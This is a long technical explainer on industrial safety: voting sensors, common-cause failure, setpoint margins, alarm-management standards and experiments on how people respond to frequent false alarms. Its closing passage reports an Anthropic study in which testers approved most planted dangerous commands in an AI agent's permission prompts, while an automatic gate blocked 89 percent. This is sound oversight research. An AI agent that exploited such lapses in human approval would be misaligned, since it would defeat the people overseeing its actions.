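At a beta factor of 5 percent, shared causes account for almost all the spurious trips in the 2 out of 3 arrangement and about three quarters of its failures on demand. The trip rate cannot fall below βs, no matter how many sensors of the same kind the plant installs. Adding a fourth sensor and still requiring two votes would lower the chance of failing on demand from 0.00034 to 0.00025 but leave the trip rate at 0.0025.

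Calculations that omit shared causes of failure can greatly overstate how much voting reduces spurious trips. Kenexis publishes a comparison in which 2 out of 3 voting reduces spurious trips more than 500-fold, and its figures match the formulas for fully independent devices. With a beta factor of 5 percent, the greatest possible reduction is 20-fold.

To estimate β in practice, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. For each failure that had disabled a device without anyone knowing, they checked whether the same cause had disabled others. Designers had been assuming a β of 5 to 7 percent. The study recommended 11 to 20 percent, with 15 percent for the transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow. The checklist in the IEC 61508 standard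 gives sensors at most 10 percent.

Many of the shared causes were mundane. Badly designed hydraulic connections made one group of 19 valves close too slowly. Another 11 valves were of a type that opens on failure, but were installed where the valve had to close. Six closed late because temperature changes altered the viscosity of the hydraulic oil. Two fire dampers failed the same test because somebody had mounted their actuators wrongly, probably at the same time. A second device of the same design, fitted by the same crew, would have given little protection against any of these faults.

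The percentages are less certain than the list of causes. Of 54 dangerous failures in level transmitters, 13 belonged to three shared events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24 percent, but counting each event as a pair of failures gives 13 percent. The records do not show whether the devices that failed together served the same safety function, so some estimates may be too high. For shutdown valves, the beta factor varied from 5 to 40 percent between installations. A plant that has not examined its own records would struggle to defend any single value.

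Using 15 percent in the example raises the chance of failing on demand to 0.00077 for 1 out of 2 and 0.00082 for 2 out of 3. Both are still about one sixth of the chance for a single sensor. The effect on spurious trips is harder to judge because Hauge and colleagues studied only dangerous failures. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against applying the figure to spurious trips, since the causes can differ. For example, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close early. If 15 percent did apply to safe failures, three sensors would trip the plant needlessly once in 133 years.

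The simple beta model also assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor at once. A Norwegian method called PDS allows for causes that disable only some of them. Three sensors form three pairs, any of which can cause a trip, so PDS doubles the shared part of the 2 out of 3 trip rate. In the example, that means 0.005 trips a year.

Using different kinds of sensor can reduce the overlap. Hauge and colleagues recommend considering this for level measurement, where a change in liquid density may cause errors in every gauge that works on the same principle. They see less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters. But technicians who maintain many types of device get less practice with each.

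### Placing the trip point

Voting rules decide how many sensors must cross the trip point. The trip point has to leave room for the time the shutdown takes, as on the fuel tank, and for errors in the readings. The nuclear industry has a formal method for setting it. ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) defines the safety limit as the value the process must not exceed. Engineers model the worst accident to find the analytical limit, the latest value at which the shutdown must begin. They normally assume perfect readings in this model, so they set the trip point short of the analytical limit by the amount the readings could be wrong.

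Suppose a vessel has a safety limit of 100 bar. In the worst case the pressure rises 1 bar a second, and the shutdown takes four seconds to stop it. The analytical limit is then 96 bar.

The transmitter has a range of 200 bar and drifts by up to 0.25 percent of that range in six months. Technicians recalibrate it every two years. If it always drifts in the same direction, the drift over four six-month periods can add up to 1 percent, or 2 bar. If the drift in each period is independent of the others, engineers can take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 0.5 percent, or 1 bar. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes past discussions with industry about which of these methods to use. The NRC has generally accepted statistical estimates.

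This calculation assumes the drifts are independent. The transmitter's other random errors come to 2.4 bar, and combining them with 1 bar of drift in the same way gives 2.6 bar. The transmitter also has a known bias of 0.4 bar, which the engineers add in full. The total allowance is therefore 3 bar, which puts the trip point at 93 bar. Treating the drift as one-directional would put it at about 92.5 bar.

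The NRC guide endorses the 2018 edition of ISA's standard, which requires each random error estimate to cover the true error with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. The confidence level matters because engineers estimate the spread of errors from a limited number of calibrations, which can make an instrument look steadier than it is. When they have too little data, they must use a documented upper bound instead.

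The standard also says that engineers should err towards a large allowance for error in their calculations. However, the band of acceptable movement in a trip's setting, which technicians check during testing, should be fairly narrow, because a wide band could hide a deteriorating instrument. If the setting is outside the band in either direction, the NRC expects the plant to check whether the instrument still works before returning it to service.

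This practice began as a response to trip settings that were too loose. ISA wrote the first version of its standard *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* in the mid-1970s, after nuclear plants had reported many trip settings outside the values their licences allowed. According to the preface of the 2018 edition, the most common reason was too small a margin between the setting and the licensed limit. Some plants had set the trip exactly at the limit, so any drift in the wrong direction was a violation.

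Every allowance for safety lowers the trip point and leaves less room for normal operation. If the pressure in the hypothetical vessel regularly reaches 90 bar, a trip point of 93 bar leaves 3 bar for ordinary variation. Better equipment can add room without reducing protection. A transmitter with half the other random error would allow a trip point of 94 bar, and a shutdown that took two seconds instead of four would allow 95 bar with the original transmitter. Like adding a third sensor, these changes avoid trading one kind of error for the other. ISA accepts a less rigorous calculation for limits that the accident analysis does not rely on.

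### Trips with no broken part

The failure-rate formulas do not include trips caused by setting the trip point too close to normal operation. Suppose that twice a year the pressure surges to 97 bar in the pipework around the sensors, or to a true 93.5 bar in the vessel, and would subside without a trip. As with the fuel surge described earlier, extra sensors do not help, because all three transmitters read correctly and vote to trip. The plant has two nuisance trips a year, 800 times the calculated rate of 0.0025, even though no component has failed.

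Lundteigen and Rausand count false demands, such as the welder's torch mentioned earlier, in a separate term. They multiply the rate of these demands by the probability that the function works, so a false demand is slightly more likely to cause a trip when the equipment is more reliable. The rate has to come from operating experience because tables of component failures don't include it. A surge past a badly chosen limit needs to be counted the same way.

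A two-second on-delay would screen out short surges, but it would let the pressure rise another 2 bar in a real emergency, so the trip point would have to drop from 93 to 91 bar. This helps only if the surges stay above 91 bar for less than two seconds.

The same mistake can occur in the limits that decide whether a sensor is healthy. Sensia's *Preventing False Trips in Legacy Trusted & AADvance Systems*, a supplier's account of one of its own systems, describes a transmitter that signals with an electric current. The normal range began at 4.00 milliamps, and the system declared a fault at anything below that, which left no margin. An operator's override hid the reading from the main program but not from the diagnostics beneath it. When the current dipped below the threshold, the voting logic treated one transmitter as bypassed and the other as faulty, and shut the process down. The logic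 worked as designed, and the setting had been in place for more than ten years.

### How a nuisance trip can cause harm

A stopped plant is usually safer than a running one, but restarting it carries risk. Lundteigen and Rausand list a higher risk of hazardous events during start-up among the consequences of a spurious trip, along with extra stress on equipment during shutdown and restart. These add to the chances for human error mentioned earlier. A plant that trips needlessly twice a year makes 40 avoidable restarts in 20 years.

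The halt can also be dangerous, as with the airbag. Lundteigen and Rausand's other example is the outlet valve of a production separator, a vessel that splits the flow from an oil well into oil, gas and water. If that valve closes while the well is still flowing, the contents cannot leave through it, and the vessel may need a second safety function to protect it from the effects of the closure.

The rough formula for harm given earlier can help compare voting arrangements. It assumes one real demand every ten years and a one in a thousand chance that a needless trip ends in harm, both invented figures. Over 100,000 years, a single sensor leads to about 55 harmful events, nearly all from missed demands. Voting 1 out of 2 leads to about 13, of which 10 come from needless trips, and 2 out of 3 leads to about 4. Two surges a year past a badly placed limit would add 200 events, far more than any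 of the voting arrangements could prevent.

Those results depend heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which neither Ye nor Lundteigen and Rausand estimate. A plant would have to derive its own from its restart history. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate, but Ye finds that engineers often ignore the requirement because such trips count as safe.

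The effect of lost trust is even harder to put into a formula, but an example can show its possible size. With 1 out of 2 voting, the calculated chance of failing on demand is 0.00028, equivalent to being out of action for about two and a half hours a year. If operators grow tired of needless trips and switch the function off for one eight-hour shift a year, the bypass adds 0.0009, more than three times the contribution of all the hardware failures in the calculation combined. At about 41 hours of bypass a year, the pair of sensors protects the plant no better than one sensor that is never switched off. The same is true of 2 out of 3 voting, though it gives operators less reason to use the bypass.

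## What the alarm and safety standards require

After calculating how often a limit will raise false alarms, an engineer still has to decide how many are too many and who may switch an alarm off. For these decisions, process plants rely mainly on three documents on alarms (EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) and on IEC 61511, which covers automatic trips.

### From a British guide to an international standard

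The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191 in 1999, partly in response to the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp credits the guide with the first widely circulated performance targets for alarms in the chemical industry. He works for Emerson, a supplier of control systems, and is a voting member of the ISA committee that wrote the next document.

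ISA-18.2 came out in 2009. It treats alarm management as a cycle that runs from written principles through design, operation and maintenance to audit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its own version, IEC 62682, in late 2014. According to ISA, the IEC version dropped criteria that suited only one country, and ISA's committee then used that version as the starting point for the 2016 revision of ISA-18.2.

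Two of the three have newer editions. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the second edition of IEC 62682, which the IEC expects to leave unchanged until 2027. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of EEMUA 191. ISA planned to start a new version of its standard in 2023 but still lists the 2016 text. It also lists newer technical reports on monitoring (2022), basic alarm design (2024) and messages that are not alarms (2023). The American National Standards Institute's shop marks ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as "Historical", a label that may mean only that its approval as a national standard has lapsed.

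ISA and the IEC use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements are mostly procedural. A company must write down its alarm philosophy, justify each alarm, control changes and measure performance. Most of the numerical targets are recommendations, so a company can set different ones in its philosophy and still comply. The technical reports contain only guidance.

The standards are not laws. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an engineering dissertation, found no Australian act or regulation that made any of them compulsory. In the United States, however, the workplace safety regulator and the Chemical Safety Board use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark when they evaluate systems and investigate accidents, according to ISA's *From Managing to Optimizing Alarms*. A company there may therefore have to justify not following a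 recommendation.

### No response, no alarm

By definition, an alarm needs a timely response. This leads to the central rule, given by Siemens, that engineers should not configure an alarm if nothing unacceptable would happen without a response. Guy's list of what EEMUA rules out on this basis includes status changes that need no attention, messages confirming that the operator's own action worked, duplicates, and events too fast for the operator to prevent. A fast and dangerous event needs a trip instead.

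The rule would remove many familiar alarms. Siemens reports that in many control rooms, more than half of the standing alarms (those that stay on) come from motors that are not running. One pump shutting down can set off separate alarms for pump failure, low flow and low pressure, although the operator has only one problem to solve.

A plant can still keep this information by sending it to a log or a different screen. EEMUA's 2024 edition has separate headings for such alerts, events and prompts. An operator may well want to know that a tank has finished filling, but if that message has the same sound and colour as a real alarm, the operator learns that the sound often means nothing.

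### Rationalising one alarm

In a rationalisation, a team tests every proposed alarm against the rule and records its settings. The proposals come from hazard studies, operating procedures, incident investigations and plant drawings. The team asks whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator must act to prevent a defined consequence, and whether another alarm already covers it. The entries for the high-level alarm on the floating-roof fuel tank described earlier might look like this.

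| Entry | Question | High-level alarm on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | What happens if nobody acts? | The automatic shutoff acts at 19.42 metres and halts the delivery |
| Response | What should the operator do? | Stop the delivery or send the fuel to another tank |
| Time to respond | How long does the operator have? | Five minutes |
| Priority | How serious is it, and how soon? | Medium |
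| Limit | Where must the alarm sound to leave that time? | 19.22 metres |

The limit depends on the operator's response and the time it takes. Projects that start from default limits of 80 or 90 percent do this backwards, because they set the limit before asking what the operator would do.

NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes the usual method for setting an alarm's priority, a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available. VanCamp warns teams to judge the direct consequence of missing the alarm, not the worst outcome if every later protection also fails. For this tank, the direct consequence is an interrupted delivery. If a team assumed the automatic shutoff would fail too, it would have to plan for an overflow, and applying the same reasoning across a whole site would make almost every alarm critical. On a tank with no automatic shutoff, overflow is the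 direct consequence, and the alarm deserves a high priority.

The team also assigns each alarm to a class, which determines how often technicians test it and how operators train for it. It records everything in a master alarm database. Siemens finds that engineers are often afraid to delete an old alarm because somebody "obviously" put it there for a reason, and the database records that reason. Some control systems can compare the running settings with the database, which should reveal when an operator has raised a limit without authorisation to quieten an alarm. Guy gives ISA's target for unauthorised changes as zero.

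### Starting values for deadbands and delays

ISA-18.2 recommends starting values for the deadband and for the on-delay or off-delay, according to the type of signal.

| Signal | Deadband, as a share of the instrument's range | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

Siemens cites a study by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, in which delays and other configuration changes cut the number of alarms by 45 to 90 percent. That range covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the delays contributed.

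These values can cause serious problems if nobody checks them against the equipment. If the fuel tank's gauge spans 20 metres, a 5 percent deadband is 1 metre. An alarm that comes on at 19.22 metres would clear only below 18.22, well under the normal fill level of 19.02. One surge would leave the alarm on for as long as the tank stayed full. For the alarm to clear at the normal level, the deadband would have to be less than 20 centimetres, or 1 percent of the range. The 60-second on-delay would also use up one of the operator's five minutes.

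A 15-second delay is just as unsuitable for the hypothetical pressure vessel described earlier. Its pressure can rise 1 bar a second, so it could be 15 bar above the limit before the alarm sounded.

In *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, Naghoosi (2011) objects to any single rule for deadbands because each measurement behaves differently and has its own noise. She recommends setting each variable's deadband from its history. This is compatible with the standard, which offers the values as starting points and recommends reviewing them once the system is running. Her objection applies to plants that enter the starting values and never review them.

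### Performance targets

ISA (2022) warns in its technical report on monitoring that a system designed according to good practice can still perform badly once it is running, so the plant has to keep measuring it. The alarm rates below are from ISA-18.2 and apply to one operator. The figures for standing alarms and shelved alarms (those the operator has temporarily hidden) are EEMUA's, as Guy reports them from the 2013 edition.

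| Measure | Recommended target |
|---|---|
| New alarms, likely to be acceptable | 150 a day, 6 an hour or 1 in ten minutes |
| New alarms, the most an operator can manage | 300 a day, 12 an hour or 2 in ten minutes |
| Peak number in any ten minutes | No more than 10 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Chattering alarms | None |
| Standing alarms | Fewer than 10 |
| Shelved alarms | Fewer than 30 |
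| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% of alarms |

The daily, hourly and ten-minute rates are roughly the same average in different units. Two alarms every ten minutes come to 12 an hour and 288 a day.

EEMUA counts a flood from the first ten-minute period with more than 10 new alarms until a period with fewer than five, so the definition in effect includes a deadband. If successive periods bring 12, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood lasts 30 minutes. VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to count only the periods with more than 10 alarms, which would make the same flood last ten minutes. Two sites with identical alarm records may therefore report times in flood that differ by a factor of three.

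The most common test for chattering is whether an alarm comes on three or more times within a minute. Chattering and other frequent alarms usually come from very few sources. According to VanCamp, ten sources out of thousands produce about 80 percent of all alarms in many control systems. Repairing or retuning those ten can lower the average alarm rate more than reviewing all the others.

Alarm figures can improve without any improvement in the plant. EEMUA accepts excluding an alarm from the average if it produces 10 percent or more of the total, because such an alarm hides the underlying trend, but the operator still hears it. Suppressing an alarm that has stood for days removes it from the list of standing alarms without fixing anything. VanCamp therefore recommends reviewing suppressed and standing alarms together.

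### What the numbers rest on

According to VanCamp, the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. He calls them a reasonable starting point and says they need more research into how operators perform. There was also some survey evidence behind them. Guy cites a 1998 report for HSE which found that operators typically received an alarm every two minutes in steady running and struggled to keep up, whereas ten an hour caused little concern. That fits a ceiling of 12 an hour, though the survey measured what operators found tolerable, not how many alarms they missed.

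Another check is EEMUA's workload formula, which multiplies the average alarm rate by the average time an alarm takes to deal with. If each alarm takes five minutes, the time allowed on the fuel tank, 12 an hour would occupy the operator fully and six would fill half the hour. If each takes ten minutes, the operator would be fully occupied at six an hour, a rate listed as acceptable in the table. If each takes one minute, even 30 an hour would fill only half the time. A single target can't be right for every control room, and a site that knows its own response times can set a better one.

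### Averages and floods

The most common criticism of the targets is that a plant can meet the average and still overwhelm its operators. In an extreme case, a plant that averages 150 alarms a day could receive all 4,500 alarms of a 30-day month in 18 ten-minute bursts of 250. VanCamp says poorly performing systems commonly exceed that peak. The plant's average would be within the acceptable range. It would also meet the target for time in flood, because the bursts would fill only 18 of the month's 4,320 ten-minute periods, or 0.4 percent.

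ISA-18.2 advises caution with averages, and its limit of 10 alarms in any ten minutes would expose every one of those bursts. The criticism therefore applies to a manager who looks only at the average in the monthly report, not to the standard.

The peak limit is harder to meet. Guy describes an ASM Consortium test of 37 operator consoles, which EEMUA includes in its guide. About a third achieved the recommended rate in normal running, but only two came close to the limit of 10 alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset. The consortium found no single remedy. It is unclear from the test whether the limit is too strict or most alarm systems fail when operators need them most. But ten alarms in ten minutes leaves only a minute for each, so it is hard to argue that the limit is stricter than operators need.

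The two targets also call for different work. Deadbands, delays and repairs lower the everyday rate one alarm at a time. In a flood, a single event sets off many alarms that may all be correct. Siemens gives the example of a distillation column whose failure can set off hundreds. To reduce that number, the control system has to detect the event and hide the alarms that no longer help.

### Suppressing an alarm with permission

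ISA-18.2 distinguishes three ways of hiding an alarm. All of them are forms of bypass, but each needs a reason and leaves a record.

| Method | Typical use | How it ends | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator hides a nuisance alarm | The alarm returns after a preset time | A list of all shelved alarms, with the reason for each |
| Suppression by design | Logic hides an alarm that does not apply in the plant's present state | The state changes | The approved logic, and a display of what it is hiding |
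| Removal from service | Technicians repair, replace or test the equipment | They return the alarm to service | Why the alarm is out, and any interim alarm in its place |

Shelving gives operators a legitimate alternative to silencing the horn or raising the limit. The time limit matters because someone who hides an alarm at the end of a long shift may forget it, and the list lets the next shift see which alarms are hidden. EEMUA's 2024 edition has a section on when shelving is allowable, so the decision is not left entirely to the operator. Shelving records also show how long each alarm was off, the hardest quantity to obtain when calculating the total share of missed departures. An alarm shelved for one 12-hour shift a month is off for 1.7 percent of the time.

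In suppression by design, an engineer decides in advance when the logic will hide an alarm. It might hide a low-flow alarm when the pump has stopped, or all but the most important alarms after a column fails. This can greatly reduce an alarm flood, but an error in the logic causes a missed departure that the operator has no chance of noticing. For example, if a faulty signal shows a running pump as stopped, the logic will hide a real loss of flow. Guy recommends that auditors examine harmful events and poor alarm performance for alarms that the logic wrongly suppressed.

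An alarm may be out of service for weeks while it awaits or undergoes repair. If it protected against something serious, the plant needs an interim alarm on another instrument or a person who checks the reading. Documenting the outage does not replace the lost protection.

### Bypasses and trip rates in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 applies stricter rules to safety instrumented functions than ISA-18.2 does to ordinary alarms. The specification for each function must cover bypasses, including written procedures for controlling and clearing them. The company must set a maximum time for a bypass and provide other protection while it lasts, such as an operator who watches the pressure and can close a valve by hand. Operators must know that the function is off, and the company must log the status of every bypass.

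A time limit on each bypass does not limit the number of bypasses. Ten approved bypasses a year, at four hours each, add up to 40 hours, which is about enough to cancel the whole benefit of the second sensor in the earlier example with 1 out of 2 voting. Protection during a bypass depends on whether the substitute works, and a tired person watching a gauge may be a poor replacement for an automatic trip.

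Alarms and simple trips that reduce risk without qualifying as full safety instrumented functions long had no standard equivalent to IEC 61511. Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* explains that engineers had guidelines and books for these weaker protections but no agreed minimum. ISA published a standard for them in 2025. ISA still lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment, but a committee member told Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that a revision was under way. The revision would add a term for the longest time equipment may take to respond, because the existing definition gives designers too little help.

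IEC 61511 requires the company to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function but lets it choose the rate. Suppose the company that runs Ye's pipeline allows one spurious trip in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. With the failure rates used earlier, the three transmitters contribute 0.0025 trips a year and the two valves 0.10, so the design would trip about twice as often as allowed. The designer could look for valves that close by themselves less than half as often. Requiring both valves to close before the flow stops would not help, because either one closing by mistake would still block the pipe.

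Such a maximum covers only spurious trips in the strict sense, so a function could meet it and still halt the plant at every harmless pressure surge. To control those halts too, the company has to count every halt in operation and review the trip point when there are too many.

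## Experiments on how people respond to frequent false alarms

The alarm-rate targets in the standards come mostly from what companies found workable, and the calculations before them used a fixed probability for the operator's response. Psychologists have tested how that response changes when many alarms are false. Their central finding, the cry-wolf effect, is that after repeated false alarms people respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them.

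The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. Three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock. The volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves, from the start of warning A until well into warning C. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was key to how fear and protective behaviour were related, so in his next experiment he used the instructions to vary how long people had to decide. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) also covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore trust by explaining why earlier alarms were false.

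In experiments that use shocks, the threat is to the person who hears the warning. Later experiments are closer to the situation of a console operator, who usually monitors a process while doing other work.

### Answering only some of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that most people answer some alarms and ignore others. Bliss (1993) describes the design in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind that article. The 138 students worked on two tasks in turn while responding to alarms of low, medium or high urgency. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were real.

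About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, a habit called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter. The other 10 percent answered either all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real and a person answers 25 at random. About 6 of those will be real, so the person will ignore about 19 real alarms. If ignoring a real alarm is ten times as bad as answering a false one, the rule given earlier favours acting whenever the chance of a real event exceeds one in eleven. Here the chance is one in four, so the person should answer all 100. This leads to 75 needless responses, while matching is as bad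 as making about 206.

People also match probabilities in simple bets. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that they did so even when money was at stake and there was no pattern to exploit. Many people who matched still rated the better strategy as superior once they heard it described. This is one reason to decide the response to each alarm in advance, as a rationalisation team does, so that operators don't have to judge the odds every time.

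In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments, with 256 participants in all, on how people respond to alarms. In the first, they randomly assigned 56 students to five groups, in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were real. The students had other tasks to do and no way to check whether an alarm was real. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most participants adopted one of two strategies, both of which left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

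In other experiments, people's responses changed at different rates of false alarms. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when 39 percent or more of the alarms were real, and clearly more slowly at 25 percent. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes another in which participants received advice on whether to spread salt before a cold night. When false alarms rose from 29 of 45 recommendations (64 percent) to 38 of 56 (68 percent), people trusted the warnings less and were less likely to follow the advice, though the effect was moderate. By subtraction, the advice with more false alarms also correctly recommended salting on 18 nights instead of 16, but people benefit less from such a gain if they stop following the advice.

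These figures suggest that many limits would be in the range where people stop responding. In the earlier calculation with one faulty sample in a thousand, only 7 percent of the samples that triggered an alarm were faulty. Designers can't take a universal threshold from these figures, though, because the tasks and the penalties for mistakes differed.

### Letting people check

An operator can often look at another gauge before deciding what to do. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against the underlying data, which took time away from another task. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The benefit remained in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, the researchers added another task, but this extra workload changed how people responded.

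Being able to check alarms also changes how common probability matching is. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss of his own studies, in which 50 to 75 percent of the alarms were real. At most 12 percent of people responded to all the alarms or none when they could check, compared with up to 52 percent when they couldn't. The 90 percent matching rate in his first experiment therefore doesn't apply to every situation.

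The lesson for a plant is to display the evidence needed to check an alarm beside the alarm itself. On the fuel tank described earlier, a second level reading on the same screen would let the operator confirm a high level in seconds. Radioing a colleague to confirm it could use up much of the five-minute response time. The evidence is least certain to help when the operator is busiest, which is when several alarms are likely to arrive together.

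### Trusting the sound and trusting the silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. An operator can comply without relying, by stopping the delivery at every alarm but still checking the gauge every minute, or rely without complying, by dismissing the alarms and never checking the gauge.

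In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed departures only reliance. If an alarm often sounds needlessly but never misses a fault, its silence still reliably means that there is no fault. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of them, and the student had to press a key when it did.

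The students worked in four groups, one without an alarm and three with a spoken alert. The researchers told students with an imperfect alert which kind of error to expect. Sensitivity in the table measures how well students distinguished failures from normal trials, and higher scores are better.

| Alert | Behaviour over 80 trials | Mean time to report a failure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
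| None | No alarms | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 real alarms | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 real alarms, 32 missed failures | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 real alarms, 32 false ones | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |

Students with frequent false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They took 1.69 seconds to respond even to real alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alert. Misses did not slow responses to the alert. Students whose alert rarely sounded responded in 0.37 seconds when it did.

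The slower students were checking before they responded. They reported 93 percent of the failures that the alert flagged but agreed with only 35 percent of its false alarms. The agreement rates and the number of trials imply that each of them overlooked about 3 of 40 failures, while each student with the miss-prone alert overlooked about 2. The groups differed more in mistaken reports, which the slower students made on about 12 of the 40 normal trials and those with the miss-prone alert made on about 7.

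False alarms also reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error on the joystick task at the start of each trial, before any failure or false alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert could safely have ignored the gauge during this time, but their error averaged 243, well above that of students with the perfect alert. (The report lists 131 for the perfect alert and 98 for no alert but describes the alert as an improvement, so the two figures are probably swapped.) The error with the miss-prone alert was 182, but its difference from 243 could have been due to chance.

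One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole device. Another is that this alert interrupted the students far more often, on 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues suggest equalising the number of interruptions to tell these explanations apart.

They conclude that false alarms damage performance more than misses do. They base this on the speed, accuracy and attention of students in groups of seven or eight, after excluding one student, and they don't weigh the harm from a missed departure. The students expected misses and could still read the gauge, so they caught 95 percent of the failures that the alert missed. On a real plant, an operator who has never known an alarm to fail has less reason to keep checking the gauge.

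### How many alarms an operator can handle

Even true alarms can be a burden if too many arrive at once. Simulations that vary the alarm rate measure this burden, which is separate from distrust. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation suppliers, commissioned two such studies from Louisiana State University. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article in Chemical Processing by two people involved in the research, gives the main results.

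In the first study, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, engineering and construction management students ran a pipeline simulator at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Each participant ran ten scenarios, five with the alarms listed by time and five with them grouped by priority. Response times were no different at rates up to 10 but were significantly longer at 20.

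At the highest rate, 20 alarms, students improved by about 40 percent when the display grouped the alarms by priority, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Students also protected their responses to high-priority alarms by taking longer over low-priority ones.

The second study tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers in one-hour sessions. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) lists the rates as 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing, the participants averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms per ten minutes.

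EEMUA's workload formula, described earlier, shows why. Fifteen alarms in ten minutes, at 19 seconds each, take less than five minutes to handle. Thirty at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes, so unfinished work accumulates even if the operator does nothing else. Real floods can reach this rate. Chemical Processing cites an HSE study in which average monthly peaks were between 31 and 50 alarms in ten minutes at 95 percent of consoles.

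The professionals also repeated part of the student test. At 10 alarms per ten minutes the two groups performed about equally, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less than it helped the students, perhaps because of their experience, or because only 5 percent of the alarms in their study were high priority, compared with a third in the student study. At 30 alarms per ten minutes the professionals faced fewer high-priority alarms than the students did at 10.

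People close to this research disagree about what alarm limit it supports. The journal version of *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the same as the standards' peak limit of ten in ten minutes. David Strobhar, an engineer closely involved with the Center, told Control Global for *How to Build a Better Operator* that this limit was very conservative, and he thought 20 to 25 could be manageable with better operators and displays.

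The lower figure is safer for design because operators in the second study had only alarms to deal with, whereas in a real upset they also have to handle phone calls, change controls and make decisions. Strobhar's range is better read as what skilled people may manage under good conditions.

In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. asked people to detect target alarms in a stream of messages. They varied the share of targets (2, 6 or 10 percent) and the time between messages (one, four or eight seconds). The speed of the stream affected detection, but the share of targets did not. This result seems to conflict with the cry-wolf experiments, perhaps because the tasks differed. Stanton's participants had to pick out messages, whereas Bliss's had to decide whether an alarm was worth interrupting their work. Removing useless alarms may help mainly by slowing the stream when people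 are picking out messages, and by restoring trust when they are deciding whether to interrupt their work.

### One dangerous command among harmless prompts

A user reviewing an AI agent's permission prompts has to notice the rare dangerous command among many harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor.

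The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran its automatic gate on the same commands.

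The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the gate blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, which is enough to calculate the remaining cells of this table.

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

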